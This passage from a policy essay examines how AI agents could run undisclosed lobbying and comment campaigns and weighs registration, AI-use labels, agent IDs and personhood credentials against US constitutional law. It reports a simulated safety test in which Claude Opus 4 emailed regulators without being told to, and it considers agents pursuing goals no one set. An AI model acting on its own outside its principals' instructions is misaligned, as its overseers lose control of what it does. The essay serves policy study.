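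The British scheme does not cover the 20,000 comments, although American law does. If the client's government were Russia's or Iran's, the scheme's enhanced tier could cover the comments too, because it is not limited to messages to senior people. The consultant lobbyist register would not cover the emails, because legislators' staff are neither ministers nor permanent secretaries.

None of these registers checks whether the people named on the comments agreed to them. The EU register's code of conduct requires honesty, but the register's managers can only punish a firm by removing it, which has no effect on firms that never joined.

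### Objector and the volume of honest objections

The British service Objector writes objections to planning applications, which are requests to a local council for permission to build. Its users are real people who want to object.

After opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque, Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, designed software that helps residents object to planning applications. They estimated they had spent hundreds of hours trying to work through the planning process, according to a Guardian article quoted in a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1159. The software scans an application, looks for grounds for objection and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. It then produces letters, speeches for committee meetings and videos meant to influence councillors. Planning Magazine described a service that sends objections to every project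 under review, but British accounts describe a resident choosing an application and paying for help with it.

The software costs £45. Hannah George argues that this "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford planning consultants, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. Her argument is strong because developers have long paid professionals to find the policies that favor their projects. A resident may have a valid concern about drainage but not know which policy it falls under, and the council gets a more useful letter if software finds that policy.

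Critics worry about thousands of people using such tools. A rival service, PlanningObjection.com, sells letters for £99, and some campaign groups encourage residents to use ChatGPT. According to an article published by RICS, the surveyors' professional body, planning officers now commonly receive large numbers of nearly identical letters. Many contain sweeping legal claims that have little to do with the project. Paul Smith, managing director of the Strategic Land Group, said that a single scheme could attract thousands of lengthy objections. His company promotes land for development, so it has an interest in fewer objections, but the letters do burden officers. At 10 minutes each, 1,000 letters would take one officer about 167 hours to read.

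Planning experts quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons also criticized Objector's lack of transparency and clarity. A label saying that AI helped write a letter would partly answer that criticism, but an officer would still have to check whether the drainage point was right. Article 50 would probably not require a resident to add such a label even if she lived in the EU, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes.

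Councils can also use AI to read the letters. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) describes a trial of PlanAI, a University of Liverpool tool that summarizes responses. The tool cut a task from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. The trial covered three consultations on planning guidance, where a summary of public opinion is useful in itself. Objections to a particular building may depend on a detail about the site that a summary could leave out.

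Disclosure would matter more if someone other than the residents paid. A developer who wanted to block a competitor's project could buy 500 of Objector's £45 toolkits for £22,500 and give them to neighbors who sincerely opposed it. Neither British register would show the developer's payment, because one covers foreign powers and the other covers paid contacts with ministers and permanent secretaries.

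## Proposals to register or identify AI agents, and their constitutional limits

Reformers could make AI-run advocacy more transparent in four main ways. Basing lobbying registration on money spent or messages sent is the only one that would reliably identify the client. The others are statements that AI was used, identifiers for AI agents, and proof that a sender is human. From these, officials would learn something about how a message reached them, but not necessarily who paid for it. Naming a paying client is also the easiest reform to defend in court, because the Supreme Court has often accepted disclosure of who pays for advocacy while protecting individuals who speak anonymously.

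| Design | What it would show about the invented campaign | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration based on money or messages | The trade group, the software firm and the price | Split the contract among many vendors |
| Statement that AI was used | Software wrote and sent the messages | Leave the box unticked |
| Agent identifiers | One firm's software sent everything | Run software that carries no identifier |
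| Personhood credentials | Very few people were behind the 20,000 comments | Pay people to lend their credentials |

### Counting money or messages instead of hours

No known pending federal bill would replace the time test in the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The closest is the *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois and three colleagues introduced in January 2026. It would lower the threshold from 20 to 10 percent of a person's time for a client. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah proposed the same cut in 2019, before today's AI agents existed, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116-7* (House Rules Committee, 2019).

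The lower threshold would barely cover the hypothetical campaign. The supervisor spends exactly 10 of her 100 hours on the emails, and the bill exempts only people who spend less than 10 percent. She would therefore become a lobbyist, if she "makes" the contacts her software sends. If she did one more hour of other work for the client, her share would fall to 9.9 percent, and the firm would again have no duty to register.

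Ramirez's bill would also treat a paid adviser as having made a contact if the adviser had the authority to direct or substantially influence it, helped plan it and knew it took place. That description nearly fits someone who supervises AI agents, except that the provision covers contacts "made by another individual", and software is not an individual. A supervisor who checked only a sample of the 400 emails could also say she did not know about most of them.

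A more thorough reform would drop the hours test and require a firm to register if a client paid it more than a set sum for work that included contacting officials, or if it sent more than a set number of messages for pay. The law would also state that a message sent by software is a contact made by the operator on the principal's behalf. This would extend a principle that already applies outside lobbying. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that AI agents are tools and not persons under the federal computer fraud law, according to the trade publication Forkast, and California's AB 316 prevents defendants from shifting liability to an autonomous system.

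Under such a law, the invented firm would have to register no matter how few hours its supervisor worked, and the public could see the trade group's name and what it paid. The 400 emails would exceed any plausible message limit. A money test would need a rule for contracts that combine lobbying with other work, so that a firm could not stay below the current $3,500 threshold by assigning most of its fee to the other work. Congress could count the full price of any contract that includes lobbying, though this would overstate what some clients spend on lobbying. The 20,000 comments would stay off the lobbying register unless Congress also narrowed the exceptions for public dockets.

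A money test also becomes less effective as software gets cheaper. At the hypothetical campaign's price of $3 a message, $3,500 buys about 1,170 emails, but at five cents it buys 70,000. A client could also divide $60,000 among 18 vendors to keep each one below the threshold, unless the law counted the client's total spending.

A message threshold would solve the problem of falling prices, but it could burden people outside any paid campaign. A volunteer who had a chatbot write once to each of the 535 voting members of Congress would send more messages than the hypothetical firm. The sensible trigger is therefore paid work above either a set sum of money or a set number of messages. Honest firms would have to file quarterly reports, as ordinary lobbying firms do now. However, Bloomberg Law reported in April 2026 that Congress had shown little interest in revising the lobbying law.

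### Stating that AI was used

A simpler reform would add a question about AI to lobbying reports and comment forms. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a regulator could require AI agents to identify themselves as nonhuman when they deal with people. In its text on lobbying, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, lists AI tools among the new channels of influence. But no known federal bill would require lobbyists or commenters to disclose their use of AI.

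Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out a weakness in existing bot-disclosure proposals, which would make people disclose that they used a bot but not who was behind it. If the invented firm ticked a box marked "AI", a congressional aide would still not know that a trade group had paid for the email.

A yes-or-no question would also become less useful as more people used AI. A lawyer who asked a chatbot to correct her grammar would give the same answer as a firm whose agents planned and sent everything. It would be better to ask filers who chose the recipients, how many messages the software sent and how many of those a person read first. The invented firm would have to report that its software drafted, targeted and delivered all 400 emails, and that one employee spent an average of 90 seconds on each. An aide could reasonably take that into account. But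 the firm would have to answer only if it had to file a report, and that currently depends on its supervisor's hours.

A firm submitting 20,000 AI-written comments could leave the disclosure box empty on every form. A detector might expose some of those omissions, but it cannot prove that a person lied about an AI draft she had substantially rewritten. The requirement would mostly burden honest commenters. An immigrant who used a chatbot to improve her English, for example, would tick the box, and officials might then penalize her honesty by giving her comment less weight.

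### Identifiers tied to a responsible party

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an identifier to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would contain a unique string of characters and could link to information such as the company running the system, its safety documentation or past incidents.

One of their examples closely resembles the invented campaign. A user tells an AI agent to run a personalized influence campaign, and the agent creates many others, each targeting one person. If every new agent's ID links back to the original, an investigator can trace a single message to the agent that began the campaign. Without those links, the messages might look unrelated.

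A recipient also needs to know that the ID arrived unaltered, came from the organization that supposedly issued it and belongs to the agent that sent the message. Digital signatures and encrypted connections can protect against some forgeries, but the recipient still has to trust the issuer, which may be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than others.

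The 2025 paper adds "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under certain conditions, much as an internet provider can identify a customer during a criminal investigation. For advocacy, this could keep a private citizen's name confidential while letting a prosecutor trace a forged comment.

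Other researchers are working on how to make the identifiers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organization's system, from global ones, which work across the internet. A federal agency would need global ones because its commenters use many providers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors cryptographically generated identifiers, which stay unique without a central provider. It warns that a fingerprint of the underlying model only narrows the search, because every agent built from the same release has the same one.

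If the invented firm used a participating provider, each email and comment could carry an ID linked to the firm. The agency would quickly see that 20,000 apparently separate comments came from one operator, but it would learn about the trade group only if the ID also had to name the client. Ordinary web forms and email programs would need a new field for the ID.

The firm could easily avoid an ID by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers or having its employee paste in the comments by hand. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could demand an ID or limit how quickly unidentified software can use them. They also say services should still admit agents without IDs, which matters for people who run their own software for privacy. The proposed IDs would also create privacy risks. A leaked database could reveal which users were behind which agents, and a government could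 force providers to identify its critics.

Two federal proposals from 2026 use related ideas for other purposes. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). Under his AI AGENT Act, providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The bill is meant to make agents serve their users faithfully. But an agent could faithfully serve a trade group by lobbying for it in secret, and registering the agent's provider would not reveal the client.

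The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915, would require web crawlers, which are programs that collect material from websites, to identify themselves and state their purpose, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026). Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version with the support of 131 organizations, as Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026) reports. The bill might affect an advocacy firm's software when it collects officials' contact details, but it would not require the firm to identify itself when emailing them.

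### Proof of being human without a name

Adler and colleagues propose "personhood credentials", which let people prove online that they are human without giving their names. A person would enroll with an issuer, such as a government agency, which would check that she was a real person and had not already received a credential from it. A website could later ask her to prove that she held a credential, and a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof would let her do so without revealing the credential itself or her identity.

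Under this system, each issuer gives a person only one credential, and she has a different pseudonym on each website. An agency could therefore accept one public comment per credential in each docket without learning who wrote it. Neither the issuer nor other websites could trace her comment through the credential, even if they shared their records. Other data, such as her browser's settings, might still identify her.

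The Office of Management and Budget could accept such a credential as the human check that H.R. 9643 would require. This would be much stronger than only checking that a human clicked "submit". The invented firm's employee could pass that check 20,000 times, but if she needed a credential, she could submit only one comment per docket.

That limit would rise if the agency accepted credentials from several issuers. Adler and colleagues favor several because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. If the agency accepted five, someone with a credential from each could comment five times, and the firm would need 4,000 people instead of 20,000. At $10 a person, borrowing their credentials would cost $40,000, less than the firm's fee. Periodic checks would make lending harder, but many people never comment on regulations and would lose little by renting out the chance.

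The credential also would not prevent someone from using another person's name, because it shows that a human is present but is designed to hide which one. The agency would need a separate way to confirm the names of commenters who chose to give them. Companies would also need another way to comment, since they are legally entitled to take part but are not human.

A person could use a credential to authorize an AI agent, which would show that the agent was acting for a real person. This would help, for example, a blind retiree who dictates a comment and has his agent submit it. If the agent caused harm, a website could suspend the privileges attached to the credential without knowing the retiree's name. But if the credential reliably hid his identity, it would also hide the identity of anyone paying him.

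The main drawback for honest people is the risk of exclusion. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees and older people could find enrollment especially hard. An agency that required a credential would need to offer a practical alternative, such as mailed comments, but a determined campaign could use that alternative too.

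Related systems have been tried, but no known trial has tested personhood credentials in a federal comment docket. British Columbia has a "Person Credential", and the European Union is developing digital identity wallets. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems around their users, describes one that identifies unique people by scanning their irises. Iris scans might work well against duplicates, but many people would hesitate to have their eyes scanned before commenting on a proposed rule.

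### Agents with no identifiable principal

An AI agent might contact officials without anyone obviously directing it. Its user may have hidden her identity, or given it a broad goal, such as protecting wetlands, and stopped paying attention. The agent may also be pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. These cases look the same to the official who receives the message, but they raise different legal questions.

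There is no known documented case of an AI agent lobbying officials on its own initiative. The closest example comes from simulated safety tests that Anthropic described in May 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4, whose instructions encouraged it to act boldly, found evidence of falsified drug-trial data and emailed regulators without being told to contact them. The email reported wrongdoing but did not argue for a policy, and no real official received it.

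The lobbying and foreign-agent laws would not require an agent that truly acted for nobody to register, because both apply only when there is a client or foreign principal. A new law could presume that an agent's operator is also its principal unless the operator names someone else. The person who set the wetlands goal would then be responsible for the emails, even if she had not chosen the recipients. If nobody paid her, she still should not have to register as a lobbyist, but she could be liable for any forged names.

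That presumption does not help if nobody can find the operator. An ID might identify the company supplying the computing power, and that company could stop the agent. If the agent ran on someone's own equipment without an ID, officials might only be able to block its address. An agency that disregarded the agent's comment should still check any factual claim in it that could matter to the rule.

Nay worries about a less visible version of the problem, in which many AI systems, each working for an ordinary client, gradually push policy in a direction few citizens want. This could happen without any system developing a hidden goal. A registry could show that thousands of clients had used the same model, but no single client would be responsible for the overall effect.

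### The constitutional test

The First Amendment protects speech and the right to petition the government. Lobbying, writing to an official and commenting on a rule all involve both. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the government does not have to listen to everyone. It still needs a good reason to burden people who want to speak.

*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is the main obstacle to a rule that would make all commenters identify themselves. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because the leaflets did not carry her name and address. The Court ruled 7–2 for her, calling anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". It reasoned that Ohio could punish fraud directly, so the state did not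 need to make everyone who wrote about an election identify themselves.

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court distinguished a woman who handed out anonymous leaflets from lobbyists with direct access to elected representatives, because undisclosed lobbying can create an appearance of corruption. The Court had already upheld limited lobbying disclosure in *Harriss* and labels on foreign advocacy in *Meese v. Keene*. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight justices accepted disclosure rules for election advertising, though the Court struck down limits on corporate spending.

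Courts usually apply "exacting scrutiny" to such disclosure rules. The government must show a substantial relation between the information it demands and a sufficiently important interest. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court added that the rule must be narrowly tailored. It struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, because the state collected donor names from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them to begin investigations.

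Rules that force people to include the government's words in their own message are often harder to defend. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against California's required notices for pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion. One rule would have required an unlicensed center to add a 29-word statement, in as many as 13 languages, to a two-word advertisement. The Court left room for short factual disclosures about commercial services, but that exception does not clearly extend to political advocacy.

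### Is AI output protected speech?

Two federal trial court decisions from 2025 point in different directions, though they concern different situations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her son's death. A Florida judge refused to dismiss most of the case and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question in that case.

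In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-altered election material. The law allowed parody only if it carried a label. The plaintiff had used AI to make a satirical video about Kamala Harris. His use of AI did not remove the protection his political message would otherwise have had.

AI-written advocacy usually resembles the California case more closely, because a person or company adopts the message and sends it to an official. A court can then protect the sender's speech without deciding whether software has rights. The question in *Garcia* matters more when no human chose or approved the message. Even then, a rule might affect readers' right to receive information. Defining "person" by law to exclude AI systems would not by itself settle these questions.

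### Applying the test to the four designs

Registration based on payment has the strongest legal support. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld a requirement that lobbying reports name organizations that help fund and actively direct lobbying. Congress could make a similar case for naming a trade group that paid for 400 automated emails. But it should keep the payment requirement. In *Calzone v. Summers* (2019), another federal appeals court held that Missouri could not force an activist to register as a lobbyist when he neither received nor spent money for lobbying. A law that required registration based only on the number of messages sent could fail for the same reason.

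A question about AI on a lobbying report would probably be easier to defend than a mandatory label in every email, because a paid participant would file the report with the government without interrupting the message. A mandatory label would more closely resemble the requirements at issue in *NIFLA* and *Kohls*. The government would also have to explain why officials need to know which tool wrote an argument, since evidence suggests that AI labels hardly change how persuasive a policy message is. Requiring a private citizen to disclose that she used a chatbot would be hardest to justify.

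Whether the government can constitutionally require agent identifiers depends largely on who must have one and who can see the name behind it. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected a Colorado rule that made people collecting petition signatures wear name badges, but accepted that the state could require the petition's sponsors to disclose who paid the collectors and how much. By analogy, Congress could more safely require a paid bulk sender to register its agents than require every citizen's assistant to display the citizen's name. A secret government database of all users would avoid public exposure but could have the same constitutional problem as California's donor list.

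Personhood credentials fit *McIntyre* better because they preserve anonymity. An agency could argue that limiting each person to one online comment stops a single sender from pretending to be thousands. But it would have to let people correct or add to their comments and give people without credentials another way to participate. Refusing comments from anyone without a credential could burden the right to petition and conflict with section 553.

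In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The government might cite the case to defend requiring credentials, but the Court relied on the state's power to keep sexual material from children. Keeping comment dockets clean is a different justification, and the check would apply to people exercising their right to petition.

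### Wider access and the reply

The best argument against restricting AI advocacy is that many people cannot hire a lobbyist. A tenant with little spare time can use a chatbot to understand a housing rule and explain how it would affect her. Nay expected AI to make some lobbying work cheaper for people like her, but cautioned that campaign donations might still have more influence than anything a language model writes.

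According to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), the consumer group Public Citizen is very critical of AI in rulemaking but opposes any solution that would restrict individuals' participation or stop them from using AI to write or edit comments. The group also wants better ways to identify fraudulent comments and advises advocates to be cautious about vendors that use AI to generate comments. Its disclosure proposal applies to agencies' use of AI, not to the public's.

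Requiring disclosure of who paid for advocacy need not restrict that access. The tenant has no client, and nobody pays her to write, so a payment-based rule would not apply to her. A company could keep using AI to write to officials, but it would have to disclose that it had paid for a large campaign. Such a rule would protect people with little money better than exempting all AI-written advocacy, because wealthy organizations can buy the same software and use far more of it.

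The reply is less convincing for small groups that hire vendors. A tenants' association that collects $5,000 from its members for a letter campaign might fear its landlord's reaction if it had to name them, and it might not have a lawyer to fill in the forms. A higher threshold would exempt many such groups, and the law could require the association's name without a list of its members. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court recognized that disclosure can expose people to retaliation and protected the civil rights group's membership list. Groups that can show a real risk of harassment should therefore be able to keep their supporters' names private.
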